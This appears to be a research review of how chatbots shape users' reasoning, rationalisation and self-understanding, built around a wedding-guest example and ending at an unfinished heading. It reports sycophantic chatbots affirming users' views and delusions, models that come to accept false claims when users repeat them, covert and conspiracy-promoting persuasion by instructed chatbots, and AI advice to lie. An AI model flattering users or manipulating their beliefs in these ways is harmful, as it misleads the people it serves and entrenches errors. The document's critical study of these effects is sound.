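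People who talked to the affirming chatbot became more extreme in their views and about 4 percentage points more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered the affirming chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased, so they were much like the trusting users in the simulations.

The chatbot without special instructions didn't make attitudes significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to. This seems to conflict with the rule-discovery game, where the default chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm people's ideas. In the sampling account, the effect depends on which examples the chatbot selects, so both results are possible. A default chatbot may well present both sides when asked about gun control, whereas its triples in the game apparently gave people little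 reason to change their minds. People also have much firmer views on gun control than on a number puzzle, so three or four messages are less likely to change those views.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots cited facts when they agreed or disagreed with people, and others didn't. When the chatbots cited facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the disagreeing one. Without facts, there was no detectable difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This is good evidence for the sampling account outside a number game, but the experiment compared agreement only with disagreement, so it doesn't show how either differs from an ordinary chatbot.

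The higher self-ratings are harder to explain this way, because a conversation about gun control contains few facts about the user's intelligence. Perhaps people who thought the chatbot was impartial took its approval as honest evidence that they had reasoned well. But they may have accepted the compliment because it was pleasant, and the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

### Overconfidence without motivated reasoning

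Users can become overconfident without motivated reasoning if they reason correctly from evidence that they wrongly believe to be independent of their own opinion. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users had no preferred answer, yet some of them still became 99% sure of a falsehood. The people in the rule-discovery game may have wanted to be right, but they had no reason to hope that the rule was "increases by 2".

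Motivated reasoning may still play a part in real conversations. *Technological folie à deux* describes a simulation in which the user's messages show confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, and a worry about not being invited to a team lunch grows into paranoia. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that real chat logs of delusional conversations also fit a model in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs, but this fit doesn't explain why the user was receptive.

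The two explanations predict different effects on unwelcome beliefs. If people accept a chatbot's agreement because they like the conclusion, the agreement should affect them most when it supports something they hope is true. If they are mistaking selected examples for independent evidence, it should strengthen their fears as much as their hopes. In that case, a wedding guest who writes "I think my friend will never forgive me" would become more certain of this after a sympathetic reply about how deeply people remember such slights. The experiments by Batista and Griffiths and by Rathje and colleagues didn't compare welcome and unwelcome conclusions, so they don't show how much each process contributes.

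The sampling account also suggests asking for evidence before revealing one's own theory. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that how users phrase their input, including how certain they sound, affects how sycophantic the reply is. The guest could ask why a friend might be curt after a missed wedding, without mentioning the new job. The chatbot would then probably list hurt feelings among the possibilities, but it still couldn't tell which one was true, since only the friend knows that.

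## Whether dialogue supports reasoning or rationalisation

Two wedding guests could send a chatbot the same messages, read the same replies and both decide not to apologise, though one weighed the question and the other only collected excuses. The guests differ in what they would have concluded from a different reply and in what they do when someone disagrees, neither of which the transcripts would show.

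### How to tell them apart

The most direct test is whether the conclusion would have changed if the evidence had pointed the other way. Suppose the chatbot had replied that a missing reader leaves a gap in the ceremony and that the friend was probably hurt. A guest who was reasoning might then have decided to apologise, while one who was rationalising would have dismissed the reply and looked for one they liked more. Researchers can't test both replies on the same guest, but they can randomly assign people to different replies and compare the groups. An unchanged conclusion doesn't prove rationalisation, because the person may not have encountered a reason to change it. That may be why donations stayed about the same in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, where the chatbot affirmed most people's plans.

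The order of events is another clue. If the guest decided not to phone because the call would be embarrassing, and only then consulted the chatbot, the chatbot's reasons can't have produced the decision. But people often sense the right answer before they can explain it, and someone who looks for reasons afterwards may still change their mind if they find none.

If conversations help people reason, they should also make people right more often, as the ordinary chatbot did on Conlon and Schwardmann's questions with a right answer. This test works better for groups than for individuals, since one person can rationalise and still reach the truth by luck. It is also hard to apply to the wedding, because nobody knows the right answer.

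The last test is to challenge the guest's conclusion. Suppose the guest's sister points out that the couple had to cut the reading from the ceremony. A guest who has thought about it can answer the point or concede it, while one who has rationalised is more likely to produce a new excuse, such as that readings bore everyone. Keeping the conclusion is weak evidence of reasoning, because stubborn people do that too, but someone who is reasoning should be moved more by good objections than by bad ones.

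### Why an opponent helps

Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would satisfy a neutral observer, and adopt it only if they can find enough support. What they want to believe affects which memories they search, which standards they apply and how soon they stop looking. In one of Kunda's earlier experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but men's coffee drinking made no difference to their opinion of it.

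If Kunda was right, people stay honest with themselves partly because they lack good excuses. An invited guest who can think of only one weak reason to stay at home may feel obliged to apologise. A chatbot can give the same guest six reasons in a few seconds, all better worded than their own.

In a broader theory, first set out in full in 2011, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, and that this explains why it works badly in private. When people produce arguments, they favour their own side and settle for the first argument that seems good enough, because in a discussion someone else will point out the flaws. They are much more demanding when they evaluate arguments they disagree with.

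In 2016, Mercier and colleagues tested whether people scrutinise other people's arguments more than their own by showing participants some of their own arguments and attributing them to someone else. Among those who didn't notice the switch, more than half rejected an argument they had made a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject arguments for wrong answers than arguments for right ones, so the extra scrutiny helped.

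On this theory, discussion works well when each side argues for its own view and checks the other's. It fails when everyone agrees, because people keep adding arguments that nobody checks. A chatbot that agrees with the user adds arguments for the user's view, and the user, who likes their conclusion, has little reason to look for flaws. The theory therefore predicts that the same chatbot could improve people's reasoning when it disagrees with them and entrench their views when it agrees.

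A chatbot may also disagree less persistently than a person would. It may drop its objection after one annoyed message, and the user can always end the conversation.

### When a chatbot argues back

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can change firm beliefs is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

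People changed their views in response to opposing evidence, their new views were closer to the truth, and the change lasted. This looks much more like reasoning than rationalisation. The effect was also not limited to one study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI conversations about conspiracy theories.

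Later work suggests that the chatbot's effect came mainly from facts. In a 2025 follow-up, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the chatbot lost most of its effect when they told it to persuade people without facts or evidence. In another 2025 experiment, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations still worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on a belief that machines are neutral.

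A chatbot can argue people into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. A corrective conversation reversed the increase, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the theory. Participants were responding to reasons but couldn't tell sound ones from invented ones, so the quality of their conclusions depended on the quality of what the chatbot told them.

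Velez and colleagues compared open and hidden argument by a chatbot. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly set the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The chatbot did this for eight weeks. Another group used an unaltered chatbot for the same period and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

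That single conversation moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hidden argument moved them by 0.034. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to support shifting by 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point, respectively.

The amount of argument probably explains much of the difference. The hidden version mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. When it came up, the sentences naming it had a median total of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who received a hidden argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

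The open conversation is the more interesting result because people could tell what the chatbot was doing. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than others rated a chat about autumn, and thought it was much more biased. Their views still shifted, whether they had started as supporters of basic income (0.42) or as opponents (0.22). People who only wanted to protect their existing view would have had an easy excuse to ignore the chatbot.

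It is less clear whether the conversation improved anyone's view. The chatbot argued against both supporters and opponents of basic income, so it can't have been moving both groups towards the right answer, if there is one. Velez and colleagues measured the change immediately afterwards, and in a separate test on social media, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later. They chose basic income because few Americans have settled views on it. A guest who admits to having let down a friend has more to lose than someone who changes their mind about basic income.

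Another experiment is consistent with the idea that opposition affects people more than agreement. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations designed to weaken people's political views made them less confident for up to 21 days, while conversations designed to strengthen those views had no detectable effect. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which an agreeing chatbot made people slightly more certain. But an effect that small is easy to miss, particularly among people who are already confident and can't become much more so.

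Arguing back and forth may matter less than Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests. Argyle et al. (2025) found that interacting with an AI persuaded people little more than reading a single generic message did. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, though, a conversation persuaded far more people than a one-line hint. The results probably differ because the hint gave only an answer, whereas a persuasive message contains arguments. If so, people may benefit from hearing the other side's case whether or not they can argue with it.

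### Opposition on personal problems

The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart with 438 participants. Each picked a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its ordinary behaviour.

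People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer messages that developed their thoughts in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement.

Hall and Hart reasonably treat the longer, deeper messages as a sign of mental engagement, but that engagement could be either reasoning or rationalisation. Someone who feels accused also writes more. If a chatbot asked the guest whether the friend had been counting on them, three paragraphs about exhaustion and an honest account of the reading would both count as detailed responses. Feeling that they have learned something doesn't show which of the two people were doing either. It would help to know whether people gave the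 other person's side more weight afterwards, or whether their view of the problem still held after they spoke to that person.

### Taking the answer without reasoning

Some users neither reason nor rationalise. They have no conclusion of their own to defend and accept the chatbot's. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep control of the judgement.

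The researchers used puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles, and about two thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set ChatGPT to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, along with a short explanation.

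People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they gave the same answer 79.8% of the time.

That last figure overstates how common surrender was. Many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway, since people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who thought "10 cents", opened the chat and saw "10 cents" hadn't given up a judgement of their own. A better estimate starts from the 14.3-percentage-point drop in accuracy. If the chatbot affected only the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted it, consulting it when it was wrong lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528), which is still a large effect but far below 80%.

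This also shows how hard it is to separate surrender from rationalisation. Someone who adopts the chatbot's answer and someone who uses the chatbot to confirm a hunch type the same answer. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by recording people's answers before the conversation. Even then, a switch does not prove surrender, because the person may have followed the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

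Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Bonuses and feedback made people more careful, but mainly by making them better at the puzzles in general. In the third experiment, people given these incentives got 64% of answers right without the chatbot, compared with 42% for people without them. The incentives hardly changed how much people's accuracy depended on whether the chatbot was right. Accuracy was 36 percentage points higher with a right chatbot answer than with a wrong one when people had the incentives, and 38 points higher when they didn't.

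The most accurate conclusion for the wedding guest might be "I don't know how my friend feels", but a chatbot may make people less willing to say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people faced hard questions that they were free to skip. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to that advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen. People with access were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident.

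The loss of accuracy comes from the study's design, since answering more questions would have been sensible with an AI that was usually right. The loss of doubt is more general. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones restored some doubt, but people still declined to answer far less often than they did without AI.

A conversational manner may make people even less wary of chatbots. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people's usual doubts about machines were weaker when the chatbot was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

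### Advice as permission

People can also avoid reasoning by avoiding the facts. In a 2007 experiment, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave people a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, people knew what they would get but not what the stranger would get. The $6 option was equally likely to be better or worse for the stranger, and people could find out which by clicking a button for free. About 44% didn't click. When the $6 option was worse for the stranger, only 38% chose the equal split.

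Dana and colleagues called this "moral wiggle room", the freedom to act selfishly without having to see oneself as selfish. Their groups were small, with 19 people in the first version and 32 in the second, but a 2023 review by Linh Vu and colleagues found that 40% of people in similar experiments chose not to know.

Like Dana's participants, who could press a button, the guest has a way to bring out the facts. They could ask the friend what happened at the ceremony, or at least tell the chatbot about the reading. By asking a chatbot that knows nothing about the reading, the guest can leave the facts hidden and still feel that they have looked into the matter. They also get a written opinion that they did nothing wrong, which Dana's participants didn't have.

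In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested how advice affects honesty. They had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. A reported 1 was worth £0.50 and a reported 6 was worth £3, with a tenth of participants chosen at random to be paid. Most people first read a short piece of advice encouraging either honesty or lying, written either by other participants or by GPT-J, an early open-source language model. The results below are for people who didn't know whether a person or the model had written their advice.

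| Advice | Average reported roll | Share reporting a six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Be honest (AI) | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Be honest (human) | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Lie (AI) | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Lie (human) | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| Expected if everyone told the truth | 3.50 | 16.7% |

Nobody could check an individual roll, but the totals show how much people lied. Assuming that all the sixes beyond those expected by chance were lies, about 5% of people who rolled something else reported a six without advice, and about 19% did after the AI told them to lie. Advice to be honest made no detectable difference. Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't help either, since those who knew this and got dishonest advice reported an average of 4.61.

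This is close to rationalisation by the first test, because the advice influenced people only when it favoured making more money. People who had read dishonest advice and knew its source also rated overreporting as more justifiable than those who had read honest advice did (41 versus 28 out of 100).

But these results can be read less cynically. Honest advice couldn't make people more honest if they already meant to tell the truth. Its effect is also uncertain enough that honest advice from the AI could have removed just over half of the overreporting without the experiment detecting it. Dishonest advice made people think that lying was more common, so some of them may have lied because they thought others did. On average, they still held themselves more responsible than the adviser, giving a rating of about 28 on a scale from 0 (entirely their own responsibility) to 100 (entirely the adviser's).

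A present-day chatbot would rarely tell anyone to lie for £3, but it is much more likely to tell a tired person that they are entitled to rest, which can also serve as an excuse. *Justification optional* suggests that people sometimes want the verdict more than the reasons. In that experiment, 1,269 people considered a moral dilemma, and they accepted advice as readily without reasons as with them, whether it came from a chatbot or a moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. That would also explain why, in the experiment by Landes and colleagues, adding sensible reasons to a bare recommendation had no detectable effect.

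### Getting the answer one wants

Participants in these experiments could not influence the advice they received, but ordinary users can shape it by how they phrase the question. For example, someone who missed a reading they had promised to attend might ask whether it was reasonable to rest after an awful week, rather than whether it was all right to miss the reading. They aren't necessarily being dishonest, because they may see the evening that way.

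It is hard to measure how often people do this, because a transcript doesn't record what the user left out. Researchers would need the friend's account as well, or would need to give people all the facts of a dispute and see which ones they told the AI. Comparing people who had a stake in the dispute with people who had none would then show how much of the omission was motivated.

A user who keeps repeating a claim may eventually get a chatbot to agree. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a test in which seven language models were repeatedly given the same false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed it, and some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it. At 12.3%, a user who tried five times would have a 48% chance of at least one agreeable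 reply, if each reply were independent of the others. Whether someone owes an apology is far more open to argument than the number of sides on a square, so persistence probably works more often on questions like that. In Anthropic's data on personal guidance, sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back.

A user who keeps asking and stops at the first welcome answer also learns much less from it. Suppose a chatbot clears the guest 60% of the time when no apology is due and 20% of the time when one is. A single favourable reply is then three times as likely if no apology is due (0.6 / 0.2), which is useful evidence. If the guest is willing to ask up to five times, the chance of getting at least one favourable reply is 99% when no apology is due (1 − 0.4⁵) and 67% when one is (1 − 0.8⁵), a ratio of only about 1.5. The guest may remember only the reply they liked, which makes the evidence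 seem about twice as strong as it is.

### Asking for the other side

If the problem is that nobody argues against the user, users could ask the chatbot to do so. Lee recommends first asking for the strongest objection to one's own view, but warns that it is easy to read a token objection and move on.

A 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gives the idea some support. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite findings. People shown such conflicting evidence tend to find fault with the study they dislike and become more certain of their original view. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but asking whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite removed the effect. That instruction turns the first test of reasoning into a habit. The guest could follow it by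 asking whether they would have trusted the chatbot's advice if it had been to apologise.

Asking a chatbot to disagree has a weakness, however. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who knew someone was playing devil's advocate did less original thinking than people facing someone who really disagreed, and tended to come up with more support for their own position. A chatbot that objects because the user told it to is also playing devil's advocate, and the user knows it. But people may take disagreement from a machine less personally. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing political argument when they thought an AI, not a person, had written it.

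Users can also overcorrect by asking only for objections. A chatbot can argue well for either side, so a guest who stayed home in bed with a fever may end up feeling guilty about it. It would be safer to ask for the best case on each side and for the facts that would decide between them.

Getting a chatbot to disagree with users is easier than getting them to listen. Lee describes simulations by Lorenzo De La Rosa and Vijay Madisetti, in which eight models held 1,280 conversations with simulated users who had delusional beliefs. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of replies affirming the delusions by 73.8%. The simulations can't show whether real users would have listened or kept using the chatbot.

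Many people seem not to want a chatbot to challenge them. Hall and Hart's participants felt they learned more from the challenging chatbot but preferred the validating one. Velez and colleagues scored replies to the same 437 messages with a program that predicts users' preferences, and openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations below subtle ones. Even people who had received the subtle replies were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, though they had used it just as much during the study.

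These people hadn't asked for opposition, and an objection may feel different when it is requested. Park and colleagues found some interest in disagreement from an adviser who shared the user's values. But 44% of Dana's participants chose not to click a free button that would have shown them how their choice affected someone else. The guests who could learn most from the friend's side of the story may likewise have the strongest reasons not to ask for it.

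## How people take in what a chatbot says about them

People also use chatbots to understand themselves. Suppose the wedding guest pastes six months of diary entries into a chatbot and asks why they keep letting people down. The chatbot replies that the guest pulls back whenever someone depends on them, because they fear failing in public. That would explain the missed reading, and the guest may recognise themselves in it at once, but it could still be wrong.

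### Why a wrong explanation can feel right

*Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) separates factual knowledge about oneself from the interpretations and stories that people build on it. A diary can show that someone has cancelled seven plans since March, but not why. Fear, exhaustion or boredom with the friends involved could each lead to the same cancellations.

Users may not be able to tell by looking inward whether a chatbot is right about them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had mattered.

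The guest could check the explanation against other occasions, but will probably think of ones that fit, such as dropping out of a school play, and forget the three talks they gave last year. The same positive testing misled people in the rule-discovery game. The diary is also biased. If the guest writes mostly on bad evenings, a chatbot that reads the diary will find a pattern of bad evenings.

Osler draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that the pleasant "a-ha" feeling of understanding something makes people more confident and encourages them to stop inquiring. Anything that produces this feeling without real understanding can therefore end the inquiry too early. Osler also warns of "narrative deference", in which people let a chatbot's account of their life replace their own.

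Chatbots can prompt sudden insights, or "aha moments". *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared people who only answered survey questions with people who had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup. Of the 94 chatbot users, 61.7% reported an aha moment, as did 19.3% of the 109 others. But a comforting, mistaken account of why a relationship ended could produce an aha moment just as well as a true one.

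### The Barnum effect

A description can also feel personal because it fits nearly everyone. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed them all the same profile, presented as if it were individual. He had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. One was that the reader tended to be self-critical. On average, the students rated the profile's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept vague and widely true statements as an accurate description of oneself.

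The students may well have been right that the statements described them, but they were wrong to take this as evidence that the test worked. Suppose 90% of people accept a reading that a chatbot based on their own diary, and 85% accept one based on a stranger's. Someone's acceptance of a reading raises the odds that it came from their own diary by a factor of only 0.90/0.85, or 1.06. A better test would mix each person's reading with four written for strangers and ask them to pick out their own. People who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

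According to *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, a review of the older research, clients may praise clinicians more for general interpretations than for accurate and specific ones, which can reward clinicians for being vague. Training a chatbot on users' preferences could likewise reward it for vague statements about them.

A chatbot with access to a user's diary can be much more specific than a horoscope. ChatGPT can estimate personality traits from short texts about as well as human readers, though it tends to rate people favourably. But accurate details can make a generic explanation more convincing. A chatbot might correctly point out that a user cancelled on the same friend twice in April, then add that they fear disappointing people, which is true of most people.

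The Jerusalem Post describes a study in which people recorded their thoughts over 48 hours and ChatGPT turned each person's record into a story about them. Of the participants, 96% found their story completely or mostly accurate, and 73% said they had learned something about themselves. The newspaper mentions no comparison with a generic story or someone else's, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the stories offered insight or just produced the Barnum effect. The same share, 73%, found their story at least somewhat surprising. This is slightly better evidence of insight, since Barnum statements usually sound familiar, but false statements can be surprising too.

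### Whether people believe flattering predictions more

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested how much people believed invented predictions. The 238 participants answered questions about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. Each then read predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from AI, their star sign or their personality. Half received positive predictions and half negative ones, and all of them rated the predictions on seven-point scales.

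In the researchers' statistical model, positive predictions from the supposed AI scored about 5.1 for validity, and negative ones scored 1.19 points lower (95% interval 0.85 to 1.53), just below the middle of the scale. The gap was similar for all three sources (AI, astrology and personality). People rated the astrological predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI ones, and the personality predictions about as valid as the AI ones.

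People believed flattering predictions more. This isn't necessarily wishful thinking, since someone who expects to invest well has a reason to find a forecast of poor results less likely. The predictions were also about future results, which people may judge differently from a statement about their character. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis by the same lead researcher, also reports that people found positive predictions more personal, reliable and useful. It appears to use the same 238 people, so it doesn't count as a replication.

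Lee and colleagues call belief in AI predictions a kind of "rational superstition", partly because participants who believed the AI's predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones. But each participant received either all positive or all negative predictions from the study's three sources. This alone would make the ratings correlate, and the researchers don't list it among the factors they controlled for in that analysis.

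The link with paranormal beliefs is better evidence. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of such beliefs rated the AI predictions as more valid, by about 0.4 points. People with a more analytical thinking style were not detectably less inclined to believe the predictions, and the estimate leaned slightly towards more belief.

### Two accounts of self-deception

If people do accept a flattering account because they want it to be true, they may be deceiving themselves. This has long puzzled philosophers, because someone who lies to themselves would seem to need to know the truth and believe the lie at the same time. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), the philosopher Alfred Mele argues that no inner lie is needed. In Mele's account, a person deceives themselves if four things are true:

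- the belief they acquire is false
- a desire or emotion biases how they treat the evidence
- that bias is what leads them to the belief
- the evidence they have supports the opposite conclusion better.

To help explain the bias, Mele borrows from psychology the idea that people tend to avoid whichever mistake would cost them more, without working this out consciously. In the simplest version, a person accepts a claim when its probability exceeds a threshold:

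threshold = cost of wrongly accepting / (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

The guest's threshold for believing the claim "I did nothing wrong" is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, if needless guilt seems three times as bad to them as false reassurance. It is 75% if losing the friend through false reassurance seems three times as bad as needless guilt. The same chatbot reply could therefore convince the guest in the first case and leave them doubtful in the second.

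A chatbot complicates Mele's fourth condition. If the guest never mentions the reading and the chatbot gives six good reasons why they did nothing wrong, the evidence in the conversation may favour that conclusion. Mele allows for such cases by not treating the fourth condition as strictly necessary, because people can also deceive themselves by gathering evidence selectively when better evidence is easy to get. The guest could easily have asked the friend.

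In 2011, the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers offered a different account, arguing that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Liars may give themselves away through nervousness or the effort of keeping two versions of events in mind, and people who believe their own story avoid both. If others discover that the story is false, they may also punish an honest mistake less than a lie. On this account, self-deception is most useful when there is someone to convince.

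Some experiments without chatbots support this. In 2019, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele reported that people became more confident about their score on an intelligence test when they knew they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Greater confidence also made them more convincing. Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi later found that the beliefs of debaters at competitions moved towards whichever side the organisers had randomly assigned them. These results don't rule out Mele's account, since people preparing to persuade others may simply concentrate on evidence for their own side.

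### What each account predicts about chatbots

If Mele is right, the guest should accept a welcome explanation on weaker evidence than an unwelcome one, even if nobody else will ever hear it. Lee and colleagues' findings with invented predictions fit this account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people expected to do well. To test the account properly, researchers would first ask people how likely they thought each statement was and how much they wanted it to be true, then give the same support to welcome and unwelcome statements that people had rated equally likely.

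A study testing this account would also have to measure beforehand how bad each mistake would seem to people. Mele recognises that people sometimes talk themselves into beliefs they hate, as when a jealous partner becomes convinced of an affair without good evidence. The partner may think that missing a real affair is worse than suspecting one that isn't happening. If researchers estimate how bad the mistakes seem only after learning what people believe, the account can explain any result.

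If von Hippel and Trivers are right, people value explanations of their behavior that they can repeat to others, so they should believe a flattering one more readily when they expect to have to explain themselves. For example, a chatbot might help a user who has withdrawn from a friend arrive at the explanation "I pull back because I'm afraid of failing you". This is easier to forgive than "I couldn't be bothered", and the user will say it more convincingly if they believe it. They can also blame the chatbot if the friend doesn't accept it.

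Researchers could test this by telling half the participants, before they talk to the chatbot, that they will have to explain their behaviour to the other person, and telling the rest that the matter will stay private. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, those who expect to explain themselves should accept the chatbot's excuses more readily. Mele's account could predict the opposite, because a friend who knows what happened can expose a bad excuse, which makes accepting one riskier. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues varied whether people expected to explain themselves, so their experiments can't show which account is right. The higher self-ratings that Rathje and colleagues found after conversations with an agreeing chatbot can't show this either.

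### Reflecting with a chatbot or on paper

Reflection tools mostly ask people questions instead of telling them who they are, so they should be less likely to give generic or flattering descriptions. People may enjoy such a conversation and feel understood without learning anything true about themselves, or they may learn something true but not act on it. It is also hard to know how much the chatbot helps, because writing about one's life may help by itself.

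*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, by Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), examines a trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to a GPT-4o chatbot, while others answered nearly identical questions in an online form. The researchers ran the trial with 165 students and then with a US sample of 277, of whom 224 finished.

In the larger study, people who had talked to the chatbot were less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them than those who had used the form. They were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options. The effects were small. Greater doubt isn't necessarily bad, because some of the plans may have been unsound, but the programme was meant to help people settle on a path.

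The chatbot in that study was instructed to avoid automatic validation and ask gently challenging questions, but it praised or reassured people in 52% of its messages and challenged them in about 1%. Praise came about half the time whether people were exploring options, describing a setback or giving a minimal answer, so they could learn almost nothing from it about the quality of their thinking. The share of messages containing praise ranged from 24% to 73% across people, but it wasn't reliably linked to how they felt or what they thought of their plans afterwards.

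When people avoided choosing a goal or a next step, the chatbot almost always asked again, and the commitments people then made were the most weakly worded in the study. People who received more of these requests reported more doubt at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. Hesitant people also received more requests, however, so the requests may not have caused the doubt.

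Few people seem to have learned much about themselves. When asked how the study had changed the way they thought about themselves, about two thirds of the 106 chatbot users who answered described no change. Users drew conclusions about themselves mostly on the first day, when they talked about their past. Such conclusions appeared in 14.6% of their messages that day, compared with 2.8% when they were planning.

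In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) report a trial in which a written exercise also did nearly as well as a chatbot. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the UK and US to set career goals with a chatbot coach, with a written questionnaire on similar topics or with no help. They analysed the 323 who passed attention checks and returned two weeks later. On a seven-point scale, people rated their progress at 3.45 with the chatbot, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help. Only the difference between the chatbot and no help was statistically significant.

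The chatbot helped people write more specific goals, and it made them feel more accountable for their progress than the questionnaire did. The paper's title attributes people's progress to this feeling. But the researchers didn't vary the feeling independently, and they detected no overall advantage of the chatbot over the questionnaire that it could explain. Conversations about what mattered to people also didn't lead them to choose goals that they pursued more for their own reasons, and the three groups were about the same on that measure.

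### Journaling and later behaviour

In the trials above, people reported on their own thoughts and progress. *Not All Nudges Land* (Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal, 2026) used phone data to look for changes in behaviour. The researchers reanalysed 369 journal entries by 20 Dartmouth College students, who had spent six weeks answering AI-written prompts based on their own activity, sleep, phone use and social life. For each entry, the researchers compared the three days after it with the three days before to see whether a relevant behaviour had moved in the desired direction.

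The students' behaviour improved after 45.8% of journal entries. This is little evidence that journaling changed anything, because there was no comparison group and behaviour that merely fluctuated would also improve about half the time. Behaviours that depended on other people, such as conversations over food, improved least often. When students wrote that they intended to change, the entries followed by an improvement were longer, with a median of 45 words against 25.5 for the others. Writing more may help people follow through, or determined people may write more.

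*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) has a similar limitation. Participants used AI help to write about what they were grateful for, and they improved on most measures of well-being. But all of them had AI help, so the study can't show whether they would have improved as much by writing alone.

### Changes in mindset and activity with Bloom

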